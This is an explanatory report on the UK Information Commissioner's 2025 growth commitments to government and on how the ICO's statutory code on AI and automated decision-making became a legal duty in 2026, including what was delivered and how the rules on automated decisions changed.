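# John Edwards' 2025 growth commitments to government and the planned statutory code on AI

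## What the government asked of regulators in December 2024

In January 2025 John Edwards, then the UK's Information Commissioner, sent the Prime Minister a list of things his office would do to help the economy grow. His letter, which the ICO (2025) published, answered a request that three ministers had sent to 17 regulators on 24 December 2024. In the first item, on artificial intelligence, Edwards promised a single set of rules for anyone developing or using AI products, and offered to support the government if it chose to legislate to make those rules a statutory code of practice. The significance of that offer depends on what a statutory code does that ordinary guidance doesn't, and on how free the regulator was to refuse the government.

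### The regulator and its reach over AI

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was the UK's independent regulator of data protection and freedom of information. It was legally a corporation sole, which meant that one person, the Information Commissioner, held all its statutory powers. Edwards held the post from 2022 until he resigned in June 2026. On 30 September 2026, the ICO was replaced by the Information Commission, which has a board. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), the regulator kept the same role and powers.

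Data protection law applies to AI because it covers personal data, meaning information about identifiable people, wherever an organisation uses it. Developers train models on text and images that contain many facts about people. A company that sorts job applicants with an AI tool feeds in personal data and gets back a judgement about a person. The ICO's remit covers both activities, but a model that predicts wear in a turbine mostly falls outside it.

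The UK has no dedicated AI regulator, which makes the ICO more prominent in AI regulation than its remit might suggest. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by MPs and peers, describes many regulators that each tackle some AI harms, with no single body to co-ordinate them. This division also limits Edwards' promise of a single set of AI rules, because the ICO's rules could cover only personal data and could not settle questions of copyright or product safety.

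### Guidance and statutory codes

Most of what the ICO publishes for organisations is guidance, which gives its own view of what the law requires and can be issued and revised without going through Parliament. A statutory code is also mostly practical advice, but legislation requires the regulator to write it and gives it a defined legal effect. The UK's *Data Protection Act 2018* originally provided for four such codes, on data sharing, direct marketing, the design of online services for children, and journalism, but none on AI.

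The data-sharing code is an example of a statutory code. Under section 121 of the Act, as Parliament passed it, the Commissioner must use the code to give practical guidance on complying with the law and may add advice on good practice. The Commissioner must consult the Secretary of State before drafting or amending the code. Under section 125, the Commissioner then sends the final text to the Secretary of State, who must lay it before Parliament. If either House votes against the code within 40 days, the Commissioner must not issue it. These provisions do not let a minister rewrite the Commissioner's final version.

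What the code then does is the subject of section 127, in Part 5 of the Act:

- Breaking a provision of the code does not by itself make anyone liable to legal proceedings.
- Either side in a case can put the code in evidence.
- A court or tribunal must take a provision into account if it was in force at the time and appears relevant to the question.
- The Commissioner must do the same when exercising functions under data protection law, or under the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR), which cover cookies and electronic marketing.

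Suppose a rejected job applicant sues an employer over an AI screening tool. Section 127 requires the judge to consider any ICO code that covers the point, but it imposes no such duty for guidance. An employer that departed from the code would need to explain why, but it would have broken the law only if it failed to comply with data protection legislation.

The duty on the Commissioner is easy to overlook, but it may be the more valuable part for businesses. A regulator investigating a firm that followed the code cannot ignore the code, so Edwards had fair reason to describe a code as a source of "further regulatory certainty". But a code is slower to change than guidance, because amending it means going back to the Secretary of State. That seems a real drawback in a field that moves as fast as AI.

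### The growth duty

The ICO had a legal duty to consider economic growth well before ministers wrote to it. Section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 requires certain regulators to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth" when they exercise their functions. In particular, they must consider the importance for growth of acting only when needed and in a proportionate way.

*The Economic Growth (Regulatory Functions) Order 2017* lists the regulators bound by the growth duty in section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015. The list includes the Information Commissioner, except for functions under the Freedom of Information Act, so the duty covers the ICO's data protection work, including its work on AI. Section 108 took effect on 29 March 2017, 21 days after a minister signed *The Deregulation Act 2015 (Commencement No. 8) Order 2017*. The communications, energy and water regulators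 (Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat) came under the duty only in May 2024.

The duty began as something close to a permission. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills said in its impact assessment that some regulators thought they could not consider growth because their statutes did not mention it. "Have regard to" is also mild wording. A regulator that properly considers growth and then decides that protecting people matters more in a particular case has complied. *Growth duty*, the Department for Business and Trade's official guidance page, accepts that regulators may need to balance several objectives and are best placed to do so themselves. In 2016 Parliament added a formal duty to report on growth, but by May 2024 no government had brought it into force. Ministers relied instead on a performance framework that they expected regulators to report against.

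The milder duty that was law in December 2024 may change. The government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill in May 2026, and the UK government (2026) said in its July progress report that the bill would require regulators to "actively support economic growth" alongside their core responsibilities, with statutory steers from ministers. City AM's *Ministers to be handed 'statutory powers' to steer regulator's growth agenda* gives Natural England, the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive as examples of regulators ministers have in mind. The ICO is not among those examples, but the stronger duty may still cover it.

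### The letter of 24 December 2024

In December 2024, Prime Minister Keir Starmer, then-Chancellor Rachel Reeves and then-Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds wrote to 17 regulators asking for ideas to boost growth. BBC News' *Starmer asks UK regulators for ideas to boost growth* reported that figures had shown no growth between July and September, and that Starmer had counted regulators among an "alliance of naysayers" in a speech earlier that month. The UK government later said the regulators together had 36,000 full-time staff and gross spending of £5.4 billion a year.

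In the copy of 10 Downing Street's *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth* (2024) addressed to Tim Johnson at the Civil Aviation Authority, ministers wrote that they had too often heard of regulators "inhibiting private sector investment and holding back growth". They asked each recipient for five measurable commitments or changes that it could carry out in the next year "within a tolerable level of risk". These should aim to significantly boost business confidence, improve the investment climate and foster sustainable growth. The deadline was 16 January, a little over three weeks later.

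In the letter, the ministers also invited regulators to say what help they needed where unnecessary obstacles stood in the way of reform. The ministers mentioned strategic steers, changes to legislation and resolving conflicting objectives. This helps to explain why several of Edwards' commitments took the form "we would support the government in legislating".

The ministers did not say what risk would count as tolerable, or whether they meant the regulator's risk of criticism or the risk to the people it protects. These are very different things for a data protection regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services, saw the wording as an opportunity for reform, though the ICO was not obliged to read it the same way. In its reply, *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth* (2025), the FCA told ministers that their acceptance "that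 we will take greater risks" was crucial to deep reform.

Ministers also wanted every regulator to "prioritise growth", which goes further than the statutory duty to have regard to it. The signatories added that they respected regulators' independence, though whether such a request is compatible with that independence is a separate dispute. The letter did not change Edwards' legal duties, because a letter cannot amend an Act.

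The letter did not mention AI or data protection. In its statement of 24 January, *ICO response to government on economic growth*, the ICO (2025) described the request as being about business confidence, investment and growth, and said that it took its growth duty "very seriously". Edwards chose to put AI first in his reply, which is understandable given what the government published three days before the deadline.

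The general idea was not new. The National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026) counts ten cross-government initiatives since 2005 to cut the cost of regulation in support of growth. The more distinctive feature of the December 2024 request seems to be that individual regulators had to name measurable commitments, signed by the person in charge, and then discuss them with the Chancellor.

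### The Chancellor's meeting on 16 January 2025

On the day the replies were due, Reeves and Reynolds hosted at the Treasury a first group of chief executives from sectors including railways, water, energy and aviation. The UK government's official account, *Chancellor calls on watchdog bosses to tear down regulatory barriers*, reports that Reeves told them growth was the government's absolute top priority. She called some of their proposals promising but wanted more ambition, and asked for a change of culture away from "excessively focusing on risk".

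The regulators agreed that they had a part to play, but raised the difficulty of balancing growth against their other legal responsibilities. Reeves replied that these responsibilities had built up over time and that she was open to hearing where they got in the way. She also promised to find parliamentary time for legislation where regulators needed it. In May 2026 a House of Lords committee found that regulators were still uncertain how to weigh growth against consumer and environmental protection, according to MLex's *UK regulators lack clarity on growth mandate, lawmakers say* (2026).

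The ICO (2025) confirmed in a freedom of information response on 31 January that it had received the December letter but had not attended the meeting. Edwards therefore wrote his reply, dated the same day, without hearing the Chancellor's call for more ambition at first hand. The government planned to see all 17 regulators over the following weeks, and Edwards met Reeves on 17 March to agree the ICO's commitments (ICO, *Package of measures unveiled to drive economic growth*, 2025).

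### What the AI Opportunities Action Plan added

On 13 January 2025, between the letter and the deadline, the UK government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a set of 50 recommendations by Matt Clifford, a technology investor it had commissioned soon after the 2024 election. The plan treats regulation as something that could help growth as well as hinder it, and four of its recommendations concern what government should do with regulators. Ministers replied the same month in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), and the government reported on progress a year later in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026).

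| Clifford's recommendation | Government's answer, January 2025 | Reported progress, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 25. Commit to funding regulators to build up their AI capabilities | Agree. Departments would identify each regulator's needs before the 2025 Spending Review | A £3.6 million AI Capability Fund and an £8.9 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund |
| 26. Include a focus on "enabling safe AI innovation" in strategic guidance to regulators | Agree, where departments identify a problem and the law requires or allows such guidance | Government had issued strategic guidance |
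| 27. Work with regulators to speed up AI in priority sectors, with tools such as sandboxes | Agree. The Regulatory Innovation Office would help to pick sectors and initiatives | New sandboxes for medical and financial AI, and a call for evidence on a cross-economy one |
| 28. Require all regulators to publish annually how they have enabled AI-driven innovation and growth | Agree. Departments would "request" reports from regulators with significant AI activities | Regulators would publish plans and begin annual reporting |

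(A sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator lets firms test a product under its supervision. Strategic guidance is a minister's written statement of priorities for a regulator.)

The government answered "Agree" to each of these recommendations, but it agreed to less than Clifford had proposed. He wanted to "require all regulators" to publish annual reports, and the government only asked some of them to. It also did not take up his proposal that the reports include hard measures, such as how long a regulator takes to publish guidance or decide on a licence. On strategic guidance, the government's qualifications leave departments plenty of room to do nothing. Clifford's wording on that guidance was about safe innovation. He turned to growth in the next two recommendations, which proposed sandboxes aimed at areas with "high-growth potential" and annual reports on how regulators had enabled growth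 driven by AI.

The request for reporting eventually reached the ICO in January 2026, when the Technology and Business Secretaries asked it for a plan to enable safe AI-powered innovation. The Office of Rail and Road (2026), which regulates Britain's railways, received a similar request that month. The ICO (2026) responded at the end of May.

Clifford added a fallback to recommendation 28. If the evidence showed that regulators still lacked the incentive to promote innovation on the scale the government wanted, he wrote, ministers should consider more radical changes, such as "empowering a central body with a mandate and higher risk tolerance". This body could have statutory powers to license pilots of AI products. Its licences would override sector regulations, and it would take on the liability for the risks. Clifford suggested trying this on a small scale first. The law firm Bird & Bird,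 in *What is the impact of the new "AI Opportunities Action Plan" on UK AI regulation?*, noted that the government could therefore bypass a regulator that protected rights but promoted too little innovation.

The government's response agrees to recommendation 28 but does not mention the central body. The idea might not have affected the ICO anyway, since Clifford wrote of overriding "sector regulations" and data protection law applies to the whole economy. Parts of the idea have since returned. The cross-economy sandbox in the 2026 progress report, which the government calls the AI Growth Lab, would supervise the use of AI products that current regulation hinders. *UK businesses to get sandboxes, growth duty expands under regulatory reform bill* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the Regulating for Growth Bill would create powers to relax rules temporarily for AI tests. Edwards cited Clifford's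 plan in his reply of 16 January 2025 and proposed something similar, but with the ICO as the supervisor.

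## What Edwards promised in January and March 2025, and what was delivered

Edwards' letter of 16 January 2025, which the ICO (2025) published eight days later, has seven headings. By March the ICO was presenting five commitments, and ministers said the regulators could achieve their pledges within 12 months. Leaving aside the AI code, the ICO clearly met that timetable for only one commitment, its guidance on sending personal data abroad. A plan to relax enforcement of the advertising rules became advice to ministers, and a pilot in which firms could set aside parts of the law became a feasibility study.

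### The seven headings of the January letter

Under the AI heading, Edwards wrote that the ICO "will produce a single set of rules for those developing or using AI products". He was more conditional about making those rules a statutory code of practice, writing that the ICO "would support the government in legislating" to do so. The ICO could write the rules alone, but they needed legislation to become a statutory code. The law firm Slaughter and May's *UK pro-growth agenda* suggested that this could be done by amending the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was then going through Parliament and became the DUA Act later in 2025.

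The letter refers to a code on AI but does not mention automated decision-making (ADM), making a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. The single set of rules was the new part of the AI promise. The ICO already had guidance on AI and data protection and had consulted on generative AI, as it told ministers in an earlier paper on industrial strategy, *The Information Commissioner's Office response to the Department for Business & Trade*. Edwards also promised guidance on neurotechnology, cloud computing and internet-connected devices, but described this as progress on an existing "pipeline".

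The ICO could mostly keep its promises on small firms and data transfers by itself. Edwards said it would launch Data Essentials, a training and assurance programme for small and medium-sized businesses, during the 2025/26 financial year. He also promised new and updated guidance on international transfers, though reviewing which countries protect data well enough would mean working with the government.

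On sandboxes and advertising, Edwards combined work within the ICO's powers with requests for new law. The ICO had already run a sandbox for five years, but the "experimentation regime" was new and would lift specific legal requirements for a limited time. On advertising, the ICO could review the consent rules in PECR and announce which uses it would not prioritise for enforcement, but only legislation could remove the need for consent. Edwards also promised a strategy on online tracking. Taylor Wessing's *Taking control of online tracking* found that many of its initiatives completed or extended work from 2024.

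The last two headings contain less new material. As a way to cut the cost of dealing with several regulators, Edwards pointed to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which the ICO works with the communications, competition and financial regulators. The forum was already piloting a joint advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, and he suggested the government could pay to continue it. He also offered support for simpler laws on sharing information between regulators. Under "partnership with government" he mainly listed the government's own projects, such as a National Data Library and a cyber security bill, and promised guidance once the data bill had passed.

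The ICO was generous in calling the commitments "ambitious, measurable" in its notice of 24 January. The only numerical target was the saving from Data Essentials, and the only deadline was for that programme's launch.

Edwards cited the AI Opportunities Action Plan three times, but never under the AI heading. He used it to support the experimentation regime, the ICO's work with the AI Safety Institute (the government body that tests advanced models) and plans for a data-rich environment for AI experiments. He wrote that the plan recommended experimentation regimes like those in Japan and South Korea. This slightly overstates the recommendation, since Clifford proposed overriding regulations only as a fallback.

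### What the letter's figures measure

Edwards wrote that AI could add £47 billion a year to the UK economy, without naming a source. The government had used the same figure when it launched the Action Plan three days earlier, and had derived it from an International Monetary Fund estimate of productivity gains. The £47 billion is an average annual gain over a decade if the country fully embraces AI, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. It also doesn't measure the contribution of clearer data protection rules.

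The letter puts the UK's data economy at 7.4% of GDP. The explanatory notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* define the data economy as the market for data plus the value that data adds to other sectors, and give a lower estimate of 6.9% for 2022. Both figures measure existing activity and include data that isn't about people, which data protection law does not cover.

The £9.1 million figure is much smaller and relates more closely to the ICO's own work. The ICO aimed for businesses to save that amount over three years through Data Essentials, or about £3 million a year. In March it changed the target to "at least £9.1m". It supported the programme with pilot results that were encouraging but did not measure money saved. In the pilot, 85% of organisations reported knowing more about data protection and 96% felt more confident in dealing with it.

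A fourth figure, £129 billion a year from digital advertising, comes from a 2022 report by the industry trade body IAB UK, according to the ICO's cost-benefit analysis, *Advice on a viable approach to creating online advertising exception(s)* (2026). IAB UK also estimates that advertisers spent £40.4 billion online in 2025, so the £129 billion presumably includes a good deal of business outside the advertising industry.

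### How seven headings became five commitments

The ICO announced its commitments on 17 March 2025, after Edwards met Reeves that morning. The Treasury's Regulation Action Plan, *A New Approach to Ensure Regulators and Regulation Support Growth*, includes its own version of the ICO's pledges in an annex. Ministers described the annex as a set of measures that regulators could implement within the next 12 months.

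The wording on AI became firmer. The ICO's headline promise was now "introducing a statutory code of practice", although the detail below it still referred to supporting the government to create one. The annex describes the ICO as "producing a new statutory Code of Practice on AI and automated decision-making". It is the first of these published versions of the pledge to include automated decision-making, which the ICO's announcement on the same day omits. This widens the subject, because an organisation can automate a decision with fixed rules and no AI.

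The two March documents differ on experimentation. The ICO offered firms "comfort from enforcement", meaning it would hold back from acting against them. The annex refers to "exemptions from specific regulatory requirements", which the ICO could not grant by itself. On advertising, Edwards had promised a statement on low-risk uses that were unlikely to be an enforcement priority, but in the annex this became "relaxing enforcement" ahead of a change in the law. IAPP's *New ICO regulatory commitments aim to support economic progress*, an article from the privacy profession's trade body, described replacing enforcement with oversight as a clear goal of the package.

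Both March lists have five ICO items, the number ministers had requested in December. They leave out the January headings on dealing with several regulators and on partnership with government, which contained the least new work.

The ICO later dated this shorter list to January. In an update to ministers on 30 January 2026 (ICO, 2026), its chief executive, Paul Arnold, wrote that Edwards had set out "five new initiatives" a year earlier. He called them January 2025 commitments under the government's action plan, which did not exist until March. Arnold's five headings match the first five of Edwards' seven almost word for word.

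The table covers every January heading except AI.

| January 2025 promise | March 2025 version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Data Essentials in 2025/26 and aim to save firms £9.1 million | Launch later in 2025 and save at least £9.1 million | Pilot of the new platform began in March 2026 |
| Seek to implement an experimentation regime and support legislation for it | Pilot the regime first, with comfort from enforcement | Feasibility reports in July 2026; the regime still needs an Act |
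| Review advertising consent rules and publish a statement on low-risk uses | Publish the statement in autumn 2025; relax enforcement before the law changes | ICO dropped the relaxation and advised ministers in May 2026 |
| Publish new and updated guidance on data transfers | Same promise, plus updated risk assessment tools | Guidance published in January 2026, with an interactive tool |
| Reduce the cost of dealing with several regulators | Not included | DRCF is developing a successor to its advice hub |
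| Work with government on data and cyber security reforms | Not included | Further data protection guidance planned for 2026 |

### The experimentation regime

Suppose a news website wants to test whether adverts chosen only by the subject of the article on the page can make money. It would show them to visitors who have refused tracking, and store a small file on each visitor's device to count how often an advert appears. Regulation 6 of PECR forbids storing that file without consent. The ICO (2026) explained in its advice on the advertising rules that none of the regulation's exceptions covers such storage for advertising, however low the risk. Asking for consent would spoil the test, because the website needs to include visitors who would refuse.

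The existing sandbox doesn't solve this problem. Under the ICO's *Sandbox terms and conditions*, a firm receives advice on how to apply the law, but the ICO or anyone else can still take action against it. With comfort from enforcement, the website could expect the ICO not to take action, but it would still be breaking the law and a visitor could still sue. Under the regime Edwards wanted, the law would not apply to the test for a fixed period. The ICO would supervise the test, and the findings could help ministers decide whether to change the rule for everyone. The ICO accepted in March that full legal comfort would need legislation, which the government would consider after the pilot.

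In his January 2026 update, Arnold reported preparatory work rather than the pilot promised in the March package. To study feasibility and design, the ICO had secured money from the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government unit that tries to remove regulatory barriers to new technology. He expected research on demand, economic impact and public attitudes by mid-February. Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth* called this positive but noted that several steps remained.

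The ICO published its conclusions on 30 July 2026. MLex's *Sandbox to test AI uses is only feasible with new legislation* (2026) reported that the ICO found a data protection sandbox with legal exemptions feasible, but only with primary legislation and safeguards for individual rights and the ICO's independence. According to UKTN's *ICO explores new data protection sandbox* (2026), the sandbox was meant for tests that need live personal information and push at the limits of data protection principles, which existing sandboxes struggle to handle.

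Demand may be the weaker part of the case. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK data-law exemptions for AI could bring significant benefits, regulator says*, reported an ICO estimate that about 36 organisations could use the scheme through 2040. That is two or three a year, while the ordinary sandbox has helped more than 25 in about five years. The ICO still expected "significant" benefits, and a few successful tests could justify a rule change that helps many other firms. But on these numbers the regime would be a specialist tool, and I would not expect the participants alone to add much to growth.

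Ministers are seeking broader powers of their own through the Regulating for Growth Bill. It would let them relax rules for a test and make successful changes permanent, according to the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), guidance from July. The first AI Growth Lab, which ministers announced in June, is more limited. It helps firms navigate existing rules, according to the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*. The ICO is working on it with the regulators of solicitors and licensed conveyancers (ICO, 2026).

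### The advertising review

In March 2025 the ICO promised a statement on low-risk advertising for that autumn. By July, when the ICO asked for views on relaxing enforcement, its *Online tracking strategy update* (2025) gave January 2026 as the date. Arnold's update that January said the ICO would instead provide evidence to government in the spring.

The consultation helps explain the change. The ICO received 76 responses (ICO, 2026), and many advertising firms welcomed the proposal. Others found it confusing, and some said they would not use a more relaxed approach unless the law itself changed. That is sensible for a business, because a regulator's promise not to act doesn't make a practice legal. The ICO concluded that it should keep its enforcement approach unchanged and advise ministers on a new exception. By then, the DUA Act had given ministers the power to create one through secondary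 legislation.

The advice came out in May 2026. The ICO recommended that websites be allowed to show some adverts without consent, using limited information:

- the broad subject of the page, such as sport or cycling
- the visitor's city or region
- the date and time
- basic details of the device and browser.

A website could also limit how often a visitor sees an advert on that site, and count views and clicks in aggregate. The ICO would keep the consent requirement for behavioural advertising, which follows people's activity over time to build a profile of them. It chose to restrict most functions to the website a person is visiting, because the current system sends identifiable information to many other companies.

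It is unclear whether enough advertisers would pay for this. The Professional Publishers Association told the ICO that agencies pay several times more for personalised advertising, and sometimes won't bid at all for adverts based on context. Asked whether the approach could produce commercially viable advertising that also protects privacy, 51% of the 59 people and organisations who answered agreed and 37% disagreed, nearly all of them strongly. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights charity, argued that targeting based on personal data lets advertisers exploit problem gamblers and other vulnerable people. The ICO's proposal avoids much of that risk by excluding profiles, but this also makes the adverts less valuable. In its cost-benefit analysis, the ICO predicted a moderate net benefit but acknowledged that the evidence was limited and that uptake would vary.

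The ICO's *Our advice to government on potential changes to online advertising rules* (2026) told businesses that "nothing has changed at this stage". The ICO addressed the advice to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the new Burnham government abolished later in 2026 (Stephenson Harwood, *The ICO at a turning point*). Enforcement of the existing rules has had clearer results. The ICO reported that 99% of the UK's 1,000 most popular websites now met its checks on advertising cookies.

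### Training, transfers and the smaller promises

The transfer guidance is the most straightforward success. The ICO published it in January 2026 with an interactive tool, and more than 1,000 organisations watched a webinar on it in March, according to *Objective 2*, the growth chapter of the ICO's annual report. The ICO would probably have had to revise some of its advice even without a request from the Prime Minister, because the annex to the Regulation Action Plan linked the new risk assessment tools to reforms in the data bill. Edwards often pointed out that data transfers underpin about 40% of UK exports, but that figure doesn't show how much trade better guidance would add.

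Data Essentials progressed more slowly. Arnold told ministers that the new platform would launch in spring 2026, and the ICO began to pilot it in March. That was just inside the financial year Edwards had named, but he had promised a full launch. Small firms did get other tools, including a privacy notice generator that organisations have used more than 8,000 times.

Arnold's letter does not mention the £9.1 million target. It instead estimates that the ICO generated around £233 million of value for businesses over five years. The ICO's annual report is more cautious, describing savings and opportunities worth "up to approximately" that amount. The estimate covers the ICO's support for business in general and comes from a 2025 report that predates the Data Essentials training platform, so it can't show whether the platform is saving anyone money.

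Work continued on the items the ICO had dropped from its list. The DRCF finished its AI and Digital Hub pilot, published anonymised summaries of the advice and began developing a "thematic innovation hub" to follow it. Edwards had also offered to support smart data schemes, which let customers move their data between services. The DUA Act created a legal framework for these schemes, but according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the government was still considering how to prioritise, design and deliver them.

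The neurotechnology work that Edwards had mentioned under AI was also still at an early stage. In March 2026 the ICO commissioned a citizens' jury of 20 people to consider the technology's benefits and risks, and the jury's report came out on 22 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *Neurodata on the regulatory radar* (2026).

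## How the AI code went from an offer to a legal duty, 2025 to 2026

On 16 April 2026, exactly 15 months after Edwards' letter, ministers made the regulations needed for a statutory code on AI. The ICO has had a legal duty to prepare the code since 12 May. The code will probably not take effect until 2027, according to *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), an August advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter.

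### The June 2025 strategy

On 5 June 2025 the ICO published *Preventing harm, promoting trust*, its strategy for AI and biometrics (technologies that identify people from features such as their faces). In it, the ICO promised a statutory code for organisations that develop or deploy AI and automated decision-making (ADM), which it presented as part of its commitment to growth. It argued that uncertainty about the rules and public distrust were putting organisations off new technology. It cited surveys in which 64% of people thought employers would rely too heavily on AI in recruitment, and only 8% of UK organisations reported using AI decision-making tools on personal information in 2024. These figures fit the ICO's argument but don't prove it, since many firms may have had no use for such tools.

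In *People must trust their information is protected in the age of AI* (2025), the ICO said that "over the next year" it would consult on new guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), develop the code and report on AI agents. The ICO's *Our plan of action* set autumn 2025 as the deadline for the ADM consultation. It also listed the code's main subjects as transparency and explainability, bias and discrimination, and people's rights and redress.

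The word "develop" did not strictly commit the ICO to publishing a finished code by June 2026, but a business reading the plan could reasonably have expected at least a draft by then. The ICO also did not control the timing, because Parliament had not yet passed the data bill and ministers would then have to make regulations under it.

### A new power to require codes

The DUA Act became law two weeks later, on 19 June 2025. It added section 124A to the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which allows the Secretary of State to make regulations requiring the Commissioner to prepare a code on good practice in using personal data. The regulations must describe the data or activity the code covers. The Act did not itself require a code on AI. The power to make these regulations came fully into force on 20 August 2025.

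Ministers already had a weaker version of this power. Under section 128 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as Parliament first passed it, they could require the Commissioner to write codes of good practice and make them available. But those codes did not go through the parliamentary procedure in section 125, and only codes that do have legal effect that courts and the regulator must respect. An AI code under section 128 would therefore have been little more than guidance ordered by a minister. The DUA Act repealed section 128 and required the new codes to go through the full procedure.

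The DUA Act also introduced a review panel, in section 124B. The Commissioner must publish a draft of the code and appoint a panel to consider it. The panel must consist of experts and people the code is likely to affect, or their representatives. For an AI code, it might include a software engineer, a recruiter and a trade union official. The Commissioner must publish the members' names and the reasons for choosing them.

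The panel then writes a report. The Commissioner decides which of its recommendations to accept, but must publish an explanation for rejecting any recommended change to the code. The 2018 Act did not previously require this. The panel has no veto, so its influence comes from making the regulator defend its choices in public.

### What the 2026 Regulations require

Ministers used the new power for the first AI code by making Statutory Instrument 2026/425 (the 2026 Regulations), which they laid before Parliament on 21 April. The UK Parliament's *Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making Regulations 2026* (2026) lists the procedure as "made negative", under which regulations become law without a vote unless either House annuls them. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, which picks out regulations that deserve more attention, gave these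 only an information paragraph in its *2nd Report* (2026). Parliament's scrutiny was therefore light, although there was not yet a code to scrutinise.

The Regulations contain little detail. According to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*, they require the Commissioner to give guidance on good practice in handling personal data when developing and using AI and ADM systems. This covers both the company that trains a model and the employer that buys a product built on it, as Edwards had promised in January 2025. The code must also include guidance on children's data.

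Arnold & Porter explain that the Regulations define automated decision-making by reference to the UK GDPR and section 50C of the Data Protection Act. Section 50C concerns law enforcement, so the code must cover automated decisions by the police as well as businesses. It will not cover the intelligence services' use of data, which is governed by a separate part of the Act.

The Regulations do not define AI. Ian Murray, the Minister for Digital Government and Data, explained why in a letter of 21 April to the House of Commons committee on science and technology. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026), which summarises and quotes the letter, reports that he saw "no single agreed upon definition of AI" and wanted the ICO to use its discretion. He had kept the Regulations general so that the ICO, as an independent regulator, could decide what the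 code should include as the technology changed.

This is a sensible choice for a code about personal data, because a firm would gain nothing by arguing that its scoring software is only statistics. A definition would matter much more in a law that banned or licensed AI products. But businesses can't tell from the Regulations how much the code will cover or when they will see it. Section 124A sets no deadline, and in April Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* found no indication of when a draft would appear.

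Murray also described the ICO's codes as "authoritative, non-binding guidance" on existing obligations. That is accurate for businesses but omits the duty on courts and the regulator to take a code into account.

The Regulations make one change to the review panel by barring it from considering or reporting on anything relating to national security. The restriction does not apply to the code itself, so if the ICO writes about, say, police use of AI in counter-terrorism, the panel may have to leave those passages out of its review.

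The government did not prepare a full impact assessment. According to the explanatory note, the Regulations themselves should have no significant impact because they only require the ICO to write the code. The ICO must assess the code's effects when preparing it.

### The stages left before the code takes effect

The *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended, sets out these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Who can change or block the code |
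|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The ICO must consult the Secretary of State, and whichever trade associations, members of the public and representatives it thinks appropriate | They can ask for changes, but the ICO decides |
| Panel review | The ICO publishes a draft, and the panel reports on it | The panel can recommend changes, and the ICO must explain any it rejects |
| Impact assessment | The ICO publishes an assessment of whom the code will affect and how | Nobody |
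| Laying | The ICO sends the final version to the Secretary of State, who must lay it before Parliament | The minister has no power to amend or reject it |
| 40-day period | Parliament can consider the code | Either House can block it, but neither can amend it |
| Issue | The ICO must issue the code, which takes effect 21 days later | Nobody |

Ministers therefore do not have to approve the code's content. They might have had to under the previous government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which fell before the 2024 election. The UK Parliament's list of the bill's clauses includes one on "approval by the Secretary of State" for codes of practice, but the DUA Act has no equivalent.

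Ministers still have some influence beyond the consultation, because they can change the panel's role through further regulations. The Act also doesn't say how quickly a minister must lay the final version, so a minister who disliked it could delay it. If either House votes the code down, the ICO must prepare another version, so the vote would delay an AI code but not end the duty to produce one.

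### Automated decisions before and after February 2026

The code's likely content is clearest on ADM, because the ICO has already published draft guidance on it. The DUA Act relaxed the rules on ADM. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* reports that the government thought the old rules were too complex and wanted to remove unnecessary hurdles to innovation while keeping strong safeguards.

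Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 applications for 20 warehouse jobs. Its software scores each CV, invites the 100 highest-scoring applicants to interview and emails rejections to the other 1,900 without anyone at the retailer reading their applications.

The old Article 22 of the UK GDPR prohibited this automated decision unless the applicant gave explicit consent, a law authorised it, or the retailer had a good argument that it was necessary for a contract with the applicant. None of these exceptions fits well. People who need a job may not feel free to refuse consent, and software that saves a recruiter's time is not always necessary for a contract.

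The new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* points out that they are not retroactive, so the old rule still governs an applicant the software rejected in January. Since February the retailer has no longer needed an exception, but it still needs a lawful basis, as it does for any use of personal data. It can rely on its legitimate interest in hiring efficiently if the applicants' interests do not outweigh this.

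In return, the retailer must provide the safeguards listed in the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). It must give applicants information about the decision and let them make their case, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The ICO described the new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

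The change moves much of the effort from the retailer to the applicant. The retailer used to have to find a justification before using the software, but now it can go ahead more easily and a rejected applicant has to object. Most of the 1,900 probably won't, especially if the rejection email doesn't make clear that software made the decision. People who don't know they have a right to challenge are unlikely to use it, so the code's advice on transparency may matter more than its advice on appeals.

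The rules remain stricter for special category data, the law's term for sensitive information such as health, ethnicity and religion, and are close to the old prohibition. If the retailer's software used information about applicants' health, a legitimate interest would not be enough. The retailer would need either explicit consent or a contract or legal requirement that made the decision necessary or authorised it. In the second case, it would also have to meet one of the law's conditions on substantial public interest.

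### What counts as meaningful human involvement

The retailer could avoid the ADM rules altogether by involving a person in each decision. The law asks for "meaningful" involvement, and the draft guidance explains what the ICO thinks that means. In the chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the ICO (2026) says that the person should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
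- have the authority and discretion to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

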